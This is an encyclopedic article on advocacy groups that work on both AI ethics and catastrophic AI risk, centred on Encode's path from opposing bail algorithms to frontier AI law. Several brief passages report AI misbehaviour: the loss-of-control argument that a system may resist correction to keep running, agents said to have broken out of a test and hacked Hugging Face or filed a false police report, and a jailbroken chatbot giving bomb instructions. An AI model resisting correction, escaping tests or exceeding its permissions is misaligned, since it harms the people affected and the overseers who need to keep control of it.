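# Advocacy organizations that work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk

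## The two agendas and the quarrel between their advocates

Most campaigners on artificial intelligence (AI) belong to one of two camps. One works on harms that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and injury to children who use chatbots. The other works on disasters that more capable systems could cause, including human extinction. The camps have different founders, funders and ways of arguing, and some of their best-known members have quarrelled in public. A few organizations work on both sets of problems. The most complete American example is Encode, which began in 2020 as a student campaign and now works on state and federal AI law.

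The *AI ethics agenda* is work on harms from AI systems in use now: bias, surveillance, exploitation, deepfakes, injury to users, and lost livelihoods. The *catastrophic-risk agenda* is work on large-scale disasters from advanced AI: loss of human control, AI-aided weapons, and extreme concentration of power. Researchers often call the second field "AI safety", and journalists often contrast "near-term" with "long-term" risks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to all these labels in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*. Bias will persist for the foreseeable future, so it is not just a near-term problem, and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" only for extinction risk also implies that a biased policing tool does not threaten the safety of the people it affects.

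### Harms from systems in use

The standard example of the first agenda is a bail algorithm. COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe, uses a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) matched two years of scores, obtained through a public records request, to later arrests to count the mistakes. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

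Northpointe disputed the analysis, and a rejoinder in a journal of the federal courts, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that the journalists had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Much of the wider argument about COMPAS is about what makes a score fair. A medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants who got one reoffended. But in ProPublica's data, about 51 percent of all Black defendants and 39 percent of all white defendants reoffended. When two groups differ like that, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters.

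AI ethics research routinely deals with choices of this kind. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. AI ethics researchers tend to attribute bad outcomes to the institutions around the software, which carry old inequalities into new systems, so they ask whose values a system serves and who is accountable for it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields. The concerns it finds mostly on the ethics side include workplace management by algorithm, data collection without consent, and automated decisions that people cannot appeal.

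The field has two main academic conferences, both dating from 2018, and several independent institutes, including the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that Timnit Gebru founded DAIR after Google dismissed her. DAIR's early funding came from large general-purpose foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, which also support civil rights work.

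### Disasters from more capable systems

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two main routes to catastrophe in the literature. The first is accident or misuse, and the usual example is a model that helps someone make a weapon. In 2022 researchers used a specialist AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than known ones. The newer worry is that *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, might help a novice do work that used to need an expert.

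In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A test that cannot rule out harm is weaker evidence than a count of wrongly scored defendants. Better evidence is hard to get because researchers may break national security laws or treaties merely by running or publishing a study of this risk, according to a passage from the same international report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

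The second route is loss of control, and the case for it rests more on argument. In Swoboda and colleagues' account, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources, since it cannot reach the goal otherwise. It may therefore resist when its operators notice that it is pursuing the wrong thing and try to correct it. If by then it far exceeds them in ability, perhaps because it has improved its own design, they lose control of it.

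The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the field this picture. Engineers later turned parts of it into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system that does more than a person can check. A safety researcher usually looks for a badly specified objective inside the software, while an ethics researcher looks at the institution around it. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the safety field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts.

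Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of *effective altruism*, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to the interests of people not yet born, which makes preventing extinction look like an exceptionally good use of a donation. The largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025), grew out of this movement. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety in California are the two nonprofits that have done most to bring the agenda to the public.

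### The letters of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. The institute's web page now shows 31,810 signatures.

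The letter covered more than its reputation suggests. Its drafters asked about propaganda and the loss of jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and they wanted audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. But they opened with the "profound risks" of machines that rival human intelligence, and the first work they cited for this was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models.

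All four objected in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which traced the harms of AI to the acts of people and corporations and urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Other critics criticized the longtermism of several of the letter's organizers and supporters. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported the charge that this philosophy has historical roots in eugenics.

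The Future of Life Institute answered within days. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) named discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as serious harms, listed regulations against them that the institute had supported, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". This did not settle much. Part of the complaint was about who got to speak, and it came up again on May 8, when Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) publicized a letter from 16 women and nonbinary experts who criticized reporters for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI.

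On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), it had more than 350 signatories. The heads of the leading laboratories had not signed the March letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed this statement. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the comparison of the two fields, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, anticipated the objection. TIME reported that he wrote on Twitter that bias and misinformation also needed attention, and that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

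Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They did not deny that some future system might go rogue, but they thought a reckless or malicious person with an AI system would do the same damage sooner. They also thought that the rules executives wanted against rogue machines would entrench those executives' own companies. They questioned the signatories' consistency, arguing that anyone who really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down data centers, while anyone who thought the danger further off should give more weight to the harms already here. They proposed building institutions that reduce present risks and could also deal with new ones.

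Some people were unwilling to choose between the two agendas. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports on a later statement that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind both signed. When the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared the statement, she quoted a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

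### The distraction argument and the opposite complaint

The main objection to the catastrophic-risk agenda is the *distraction argument*: attention to future catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues (one of whom, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute) reconstruct it from newspaper pieces and interviews before testing it step by step. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

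1. It feeds hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts from today's harms because it has these effects, whether or not extinction is likely. Roytburg and Miller give a version in which the likelihood does matter: money, talent and attention are limited, and devoting them to improbable disasters delays justice for the people AI already harms, who often belong to marginalized groups.

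The complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that AI ethics work is too vague to implement. Telling an engineer to make a system "just" or "inclusive" doesn't explain how to design or train it, even if the goal is sound. The best-known criticism of this vagueness, *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022), comes from a writer who shares the ethics side's concerns. Munn criticizes the published codes of principles, and found lists of more than 80 of them. He points out that even oil companies can claim to be using AI for "sustainability". He also cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics had no discernible effect on their decisions. He makes a distraction argument of his own, that effort put into principles does not go into auditing or enforceable law.

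According to Bristow and colleagues, catastrophic-risk advocates also think that their critics dismiss loss of control without good arguments, and that working only on present harms may be futile if a catastrophe is coming. Much of the quarrel stems from disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. People who think it is coming and people who think it close to impossible will disagree about where the money should go, and each side may doubt the other's good faith.

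### Some terms from American law and lobbying

Campaigners on both agendas take their demands to legislatures and courts, and American tax law affects how they do it. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and may do some election work, but its donors generally get no charitable deduction. Many advocacy groups therefore run one of each kind.

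In California, a *bill sponsor* is an outside organization that formally backs a bill and helps the legislator who wrote it with drafting and negotiation. *Preemption* means that a federal law or order blocks or overrides state laws, in this case those on AI. An *amicus brief* is a written argument that a person or group files to try to influence the court in a lawsuit to which they are not a party.

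Bristow and colleagues found that advocates on each side already distrust the same companies and support many of the same policies, so a group might want to work on both agendas. Its staff may also expect a legislator with no interest in extinction risk to vote for safety rules after a chatbot has harmed a child.

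## What it means for a group to work on both agendas

Almost anyone who campaigns on AI can say that both agendas matter, as the Future of Life Institute and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety did in 2023. Saying so takes little effort, and many groups do it, so it doesn't show that a group is one of the few that work on both sets of problems.

A *spanning organization* is a single group that spends its own staff time and political capital on both agendas. Three questions help to identify one:

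1. What does it say? It should treat harms from both agendas as its own business in its mission statement, testimony or published positions.
2. Where do its staff time and money go? Some of its people should be working on each agenda, including in months when neither is in the news.
3. Has it spent political capital on both? Political capital is a group's goodwill with legislators, donors, members and allies. A group uses some of it up whenever it backs something that some of those people oppose.

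Staff time is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. American nonprofits file public tax returns, but these describe spending by broad program, and a charity that lists an "AI policy" program need not report how much of it went to deepfakes and how much to bioweapons. Job titles, publications and court filings give a rough idea of how staff divide their time. Political capital is easier to trace because groups usually use it in public, by sponsoring a bill, suing a company or opposing a governor whose signature they will need next year. Encode, which campaigned against bail algorithms before it sponsored bills on frontier models, meets all three criteria.

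Other arrangements can resemble a group that works on both agendas. In a *coalition*, separate groups act together on one aim while each keeps its own agenda. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, a group of nonprofits including Consumer Reports and Accountable Tech collected more than 60,000 signatures against it, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). The ban would have blocked enforcement of state laws on both deepfakes and frontier models, so both camps had reason to oppose it without taking up each other's work. A *convening body*, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, mainly brings people from both sides together and produces common texts. Its staff may think about both agendas without ever lobbying for a bill on either.

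A group with a single agenda can also sign someone else's letter. The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Signing may annoy a few allies, but it takes no staff time afterward.

### Four ways of dealing with the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose comparison of the two research fields dates from March 2026, sort people's behavior toward the other field into four modes.

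In *radical confrontation*, people try to discredit the other side. This can reveal real disagreements, such as whether a probability estimate is good evidence of a risk, but it easily turns into attacks on motives.

*Disengagement* means refusing to join the quarrel. Researchers who choose it get on with their work and keep their funding out of political fights. But they leave caricatures unchallenged, such as the idea that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist or that everyone in AI ethics denies that AI is capable of much.

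*Compartmentalized coexistence* is common at conferences and on standards committees. People from both fields attend, but one team works on fairness and another on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend), and nobody asks how each team's work affects the other's. This arrangement suits a broad coalition that wants to show regulators a united front. But problems that involve both fields may get no attention. For instance, researchers have found that some methods for reducing toxic speech in language models also bias the models against marginalized groups. Coexistence also lets one side cite the other's concerns to deflect criticism while changing nothing about its own work.

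*Critical bridging* means cooperating on shared problems while stating disagreements openly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples include workshops built around structured disagreement and evaluations that the two fields design together. They favor it for research problems but accept that any of the other modes may suit some situations better.

To find out how common each mode is, they took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and each combination of high and low corresponds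 to a mode. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not get.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

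In 95.4 percent of the papers, researchers did not engage with the other field. Among the rest, ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to confront the other field, and safety researchers were nearly twice as likely to bridge the two.

The 95.4 percent needs some care. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot tell refusal from silence. Someone who writes about fairness in credit scoring may have no reason to mention loss of control, and the paper still counts as disengaged. (Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.)

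The scoring was also difficult. The two researchers checked the model's scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. At first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures are not a fully independent check. They also reread only 100 of the papers that the model had rated as disengaged, so they may have missed some bridging work among the other 3,000 or so. These problems probably don't change the basic finding that few researchers in either field write about the other in any depth.

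### From papers to organizations

The percentages don't measure how many advocacy groups work on both agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding, lobbying and social life in the two communities out of their study, and they suspect that such factors may be the main causes of confrontation. These factors are central for an advocacy group. Unlike a researcher who publishes a paper bridging the two agendas, a campaigner who supports the other side's bill may lose a donor and a committee vote. An organization can also change its agenda within a year, while a published paper stays the same.

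The modes still help describe what happens inside a group. A spanning organization might have one team working on chatbots and children and another on biological weapons, and spend political capital on both, while the two teams rarely talk to each other. This is compartmentalized coexistence. A think tank might instead publish careful work on how the two agendas connect but lobby on only one.

The study also suggests where cooperation is easiest. About 31 percent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning about how AI systems should behave, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against adversarial attacks, a standard subject in safety research that came up in 20 percent of the disengaged papers. The two fields overlap mostly on values and governance, which are also the subjects advocacy groups work on.

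However, only one of the 21 bridging papers from the ethics side discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with 13 of the 38 from the safety side. Ethics researchers write a good deal about audits in their own papers, but little work connects those audits to the ones safety researchers want. A group that lobbies for both kinds may have to make that connection itself.

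### Five groups that are hard to place

The Center for Humane Technology made its name criticizing social media. Its co-founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin turned to advanced AI in a 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which they warned that companies racing to release powerful models risked catastrophe. Much of the center's recent work has been on harm to chatbot users. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, the center advised the lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death, and helped publicize the suit when they filed it in August 2025. It also briefed the plaintiffs' lawyers in a case against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, according to a second *Litigation Case Study*. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) reported that by January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google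 seemed close to settling several such suits. The center also blames the race for market dominance for the harm to Raine, so it attributes both kinds of risk to the same cause. Its public statements clearly cover both agendas, but it has used its political influence most visibly on ethics, and its best-known work on catastrophe consists of talks and signed statements.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, is mainly concerned with advanced AI and is best known for the pause letter. It has also backed regulations against present harms, which is more than groups that only mention those harms have done, and it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside unions and child-safety groups. Size complicates the judgment, since a wealthy organization could spend a twentieth of its budget on present harms and still outspend a small group that worked on nothing else. On balance, the institute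 is a catastrophic-risk organization with a wide range of allies.

Whether a group counts as working on both agendas can depend on when it did the work. In early 2024, the British nonprofit ControlAI campaigned for laws against deepfakes that would make both the people who use the tools and the companies that supply them liable. It now concentrates on persuading legislators to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Extinction was its concern from the beginning, and it took up deepfakes for only one campaign. That campaign was real work on a present harm, so ControlAI would count as working on both agendas if everything it has ever done were included.

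Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. In October 2024 it and a technology trade association organized a letter urging Congress to permanently establish the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models. In June 2025 it helped coordinate the petition against the ban on state AI laws, as Common Sense Media reported. The petition makes the group an ally of the ethics campaigners, but it is weak evidence that the group works on both agendas, because a group interested only in frontier models would have had the same reason to join. Stronger evidence would be a campaign on workplace surveillance or chatbots when no common threat was uniting the two camps.

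Economic Security California Action came to frontier AI from economic policy. It co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. When the Assembly passed the bill, the group's director, Teri Olle, focused mostly on a planned public cloud called CalCompute. In the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), she argued that innovation and public safety both suffer when a handful of giants control a market. The bill also required developers to report serious safety incidents and protected employees who expose risks. The group therefore used its influence to support part of the catastrophic-risk agenda, through a bill that also offered something it wanted for economic reasons. That makes it closer to an ally than to an organization that spans both agendas, although its worry about concentrated power belongs to some extent to both.

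### Public Citizen and the suit to stop frontier development

The hardest case is Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971. Until recently its AI work was almost entirely about ethics. *Regulating AI in the States* (Beller, 2025) reports that the group began a campaign in 2023 for laws against election deepfakes in all 50 states, and had drafted five model bills by late 2025. Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* now contains seven, on subjects such as AI decisions about health coverage, chatbots in toys, and smart glasses that could identify strangers, but none on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 the group was also pressing OpenAI to withdraw its video generator Sora 2, and the government to stop using the chatbot Grok because of bias and inaccuracy.

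Public Citizen's tone changed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal work on AI, responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* by calling for mandatory safety testing, independent audits, and regulators with the power to remove dangerous systems. He treated both the hack and Grok's nonconsensual deepfakes as failures of self-regulation.

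On November 12 Public Citizen went much further. With the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, it sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The four groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

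*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with things that AI agents have already done, such as trying to hack a university's digital library and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs present these as early examples of a loss of control that could lead to far worse, including biological attacks and human extinction. They rely mainly on statements by the companies' own leaders. They cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimates about a 25 percent chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Here a consumer group accepts executives' warnings, which people who make the distraction argument usually treat as hype, and uses them against the companies.

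Public Citizen made its demand before it had its present reasons for it. Common Dreams reported in 2023 on a study in which the group had already called for a pause in generative AI, arguing that companies could not be trusted to regulate away the harms of products they were rushing out. State officials have recently combined the agendas in a similar way. Claims Journal reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, and asked for limits on self-improving models as part of the remedy.

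The plaintiffs in the November suit also say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to Swenson. This is relevant to how the groups divide staff time, but they had a legal reason to say it. To sue under this California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and in 2023 the state's supreme court accepted an advocacy group's diverted staff time as such a loss. If the companies contest the claim, the four groups may have to show who worked on what, which tax returns don't show.

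Public Citizen is suing five of the richest companies in the world, which takes more commitment than signing a declaration. It has continued its earlier work, so it has added to its agenda without changing sides. It now meets the tests of both statements and political capital. But a single lawsuit could turn out to be a temporary effort, as ControlAI's work on deepfakes was. The evidence would be stronger if Public Citizen staff were still working on frontier models after the case ends.

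## Encode, from bail algorithms to frontier AI law

Sneha Revanur, the daughter of two software engineers, grew up in San Jose, in Silicon Valley. As a teenager she read ProPublica's investigation of racial bias in the COMPAS risk scores. Until then she had thought algorithms were neutral. In 2020, when she was 15, she learned that Californians would soon vote on using similar programs in courts statewide, and she started a campaign against the proposal. She recalled in Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that 20 or 30 students joined at first, many from her own school or others nearby.

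### Proposition 25

California's legislature had voted in 2018 to abolish cash bail, the system in which defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial. Senate Bill 10 would replace it with risk assessment, in which an algorithm estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit another crime. Courts would generally release people with low scores and could hold people with high ones.

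The law never took effect. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose members would have lost their California business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25. A no vote would strike down the law and leave cash bail in place. Two civil rights groups that disliked cash bail, Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also opposed the measure, according to *'An uprising'*, The Christian Science Monitor's 2021 profile of Revanur's group.

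Revanur's students phoned voters, made explanatory material and worked with community organizations. In November 2020 the measure lost by 13 points, or about 2.1 million votes. A few dozen teenagers probably had little effect on a margin that large, especially since the bail industry was also campaigning against the measure. Its defeat left California with a bail system that Revanur considers unjust, but the campaign gave her a network of students who wanted to do more.

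### Student chapters and surveillance

The network became Encode Justice. By late 2021 it had more than a dozen chapters across the United States, and its members had lobbied on surveillance rules in Baltimore, a privacy bill in Washington State and a national ban on facial recognition. The Christian Science Monitor also reported that they were planning school protests with the ACLU of Massachusetts and giving online talks about algorithmic bias to high school classes. Encode Justice later listed more than 50 chapters on its website and said it had contributed to ordinances restricting surveillance in cities including Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle.

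In June 2024, the digital rights group EFF interviewed the leader of Encode's North Carolina chapter about its work. She said members had lobbied the town of Cary to adopt an ACLU model bill on police surveillance, and state legislators to protect young people's data. They had also collected students' accounts of surveillance in schools, and hoped to campaign on how surveillance affects immigrants.

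None of those projects involved frontier models, but by then the national organization was co-sponsoring SB 1047, California's first major bill on catastrophic AI risk. The chapters and the national staff worked on different agendas under one name, much like the compartmentalized coexistence Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe among researchers.

### The turn after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during Revanur's first year of college. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she said that friends had already tried to persuade her to take catastrophic risk seriously, without much success. She had doubted that AI would become very capable. In 2020, she feared that people would overrate biased or unreliable programs and let them make decisions for the sake of efficiency. Using a language model every day convinced her that she had underestimated AI, and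 she now worries more about society underestimating it than overrating it.

In 2020 she already expected people to give machines more and more authority, with criminal justice as her main example. She kept that concern but changed her mind about how capable the machines would be. She could take up catastrophic risk and still care about bail algorithms, although she eventually had to decide how to divide her group's time.

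The change was visible by 2023, when the group issued a joint statement with the Future of Life Institute. In her interview with Drollette late that year, Revanur said that organizations like hers were shifting toward preparing for catastrophic threats while keeping present harms in mind. She cited a version of ChatGPT that users had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions, and the drug-discovery system that had designed chemical weapons.

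In May 2024 Encode Justice published AI 2030, a list of policies for world leaders to enact by the end of the decade. Revanur and Adam Billen, then its policy director, explained the platform in an interview. They wanted people to be able to opt out of companies' algorithms and AI tools, and to know when they were talking to a machine. Billen complained about the chatbot Snapchat had fixed to the top of users' screens. He thought watermarks on AI-generated material were among the easier demands. The platform also called for a global AI authority that would include the United States, the European Union, China and India, but Revanur expected this to take years and meet international resistance.

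AI 2030 was a broad platform for a group made up mostly of students. The group could easily publish demands about both Snapchat and a world regulator, but lobbying for all of them would have taken far more people than it had.

### From volunteers to a professional staff

By late 2024 the group was calling itself Encode instead of Encode Justice, dropping the word that connected it most clearly to its beginnings. Revanur had told Drollette a year earlier that she chose the original name with great care because it expressed the aim of building justice into technology from the start.

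In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode told a federal court that it had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025. Revanur, still a student, was not one of them. By mid-2026 Encode listed a team of ten, mostly in Washington, and described itself as "a small advocacy team".

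Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the volunteer network had not been worth the effort. Encode could get many students to call their members of Congress but struggled to turn those calls into political results. She also doubted that she could honestly speak for the public, because people's views on AI vary widely and are often not fully formed. She now prefers to bring in groups that already know what they want, such as child-safety organizations and mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and let them speak for themselves.

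In its 2024 brief, Encode argued that it was "uniquely qualified" to speak for the public interest because it represented a movement of young people. Revanur's later view is more careful, but makes Encode more dependent on its partners because it can no longer tell legislators that it represents members of its own.

The decision probably changed the agenda as well as the method. Student chapters had done much of the local work on police and school surveillance, and a ten-person office that concentrates on Congress and a few large states is unlikely to lobby a town council like Cary's.

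The new staff's backgrounds also reflect the shift toward frontier AI. According to Encode's staff page, general counsel Nathan Calvin and senior policy counsel Brian McGrail used to work at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Seve Christian, who runs Encode's California work, was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53. Another adviser came from biosecurity research. Jesse Rothman has the closest link to Encode's first campaign, having directed an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice, but he now manages coalitions for AI safety legislation and oversight. None of the ten staff members has a title that mentions policing, bias or surveillance. Billen, now co-executive director, has worked on deepfakes and AI companions as well as frontier AI laws.

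### Changing self-descriptions

In 2021 Revanur spoke of an uprising for "algorithmic justice". A few years later, Encode Justice described itself as a youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" that would address "the full spectrum of AI risks". On its website, the group listed algorithmic bias, misinformation and lost jobs alongside the loss of human control, and called the choice between current harms and emerging threats a false one.

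Encode's 2026 homepage has the slogan "pro-human pro-AI". Its opening statement now warns that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty or escape human control. The first and last of these dangers belong to the catastrophic-risk agenda. The statement does not mention bias or equality, though "individual liberty" might include surveillance concerns, and a conservative legislator could use the same phrase.

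Encode's campaigns are better evidence of what it works on than this sequence of self-descriptions, because it has also described itself differently to different audiences at the same time. In December 2024 it called itself "a youth-led organization" in a release about deepfakes and "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" in one about nuclear weapons. Both releases are still on its website. In a release about OpenAI that same month, Encode (2024) promised policies to "maintain American dominance in artificial intelligence". Encode lobbies both parties, so it has good reasons to vary its language.

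### Eight wins, sorted by agenda

Encode listed eight recent successes on its 2026 homepage:

| Encode's listed win | What it did | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Made frontier developers disclose safety measures and protected whistleblowers | Catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Required disclosure and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices | Catastrophic risk |
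| Defeat of the ten-year moratorium | Kept Congress from blocking state AI laws | Both |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Made it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent | Ethics |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Preserved some nonprofit control over safety | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Nuclear-launch provision | Set a policy of human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Catastrophic risk |
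| Military research language | Asked a Pentagon research agency to study AI reliability, interpretability and hardware security | Mainly catastrophic risk |

The clearest ethics campaign on the list concerned sexual deepfakes. In December 2024 Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation organized a letter in which more than 30 groups urged House leaders to pass two bills the Senate had already approved. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would punish people who publish intimate images without consent and require platforms to remove the images, and the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. The signatories listed in Encode's announcement included groups as different as Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project and RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence. The two organizers also started a petition at StopAIFakes.com.

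The House did not vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the session ended, so Congress had to start again in 2025. President Trump signed it that May. Encode's share of the credit is hard to measure because many larger groups also backed the bill and senators from both parties sponsored it. But Encode spent time and goodwill on a present harm when no threat to state laws was giving the two camps a reason to work together. Americans for Responsible Innovation did the same, which is better evidence that it works on both agendas than its later petition against the moratorium.

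That same December, President Biden signed a defense bill whose Section 1638 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but leaves the decision to use a nuclear weapon to people. Encode said that it had worked on the text with the staff of both Armed Services committees and led a coalition that included former defense officials and arms control experts. Sunny Gandhi, then its vice president of political affairs, said that there had been "zero laws" on the subject. That was a fair claim about statutes, though the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop". Section 1638 put that policy into law, so a president cannot drop it without Congress.

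The military research item Encode obtained is weaker because it is in the report accompanying a Senate spending bill for 2026. Agencies usually follow instructions in these reports but have no legal duty to do so.

By this count, six of the eight wins belong wholly or mainly to the catastrophic-risk agenda. The list is limited evidence because it omits failures, unfinished work and everything from the group's first years, including Proposition 25. Encode has also worked on issues involving chatbots and children. In October 2024 it called for stronger protections after the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself, sued Character.AI. In January 2025 it joined the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, a companion app. The groups accused the company behind the app of deceptive marketing and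 of encouraging emotional dependence on its chatbots.

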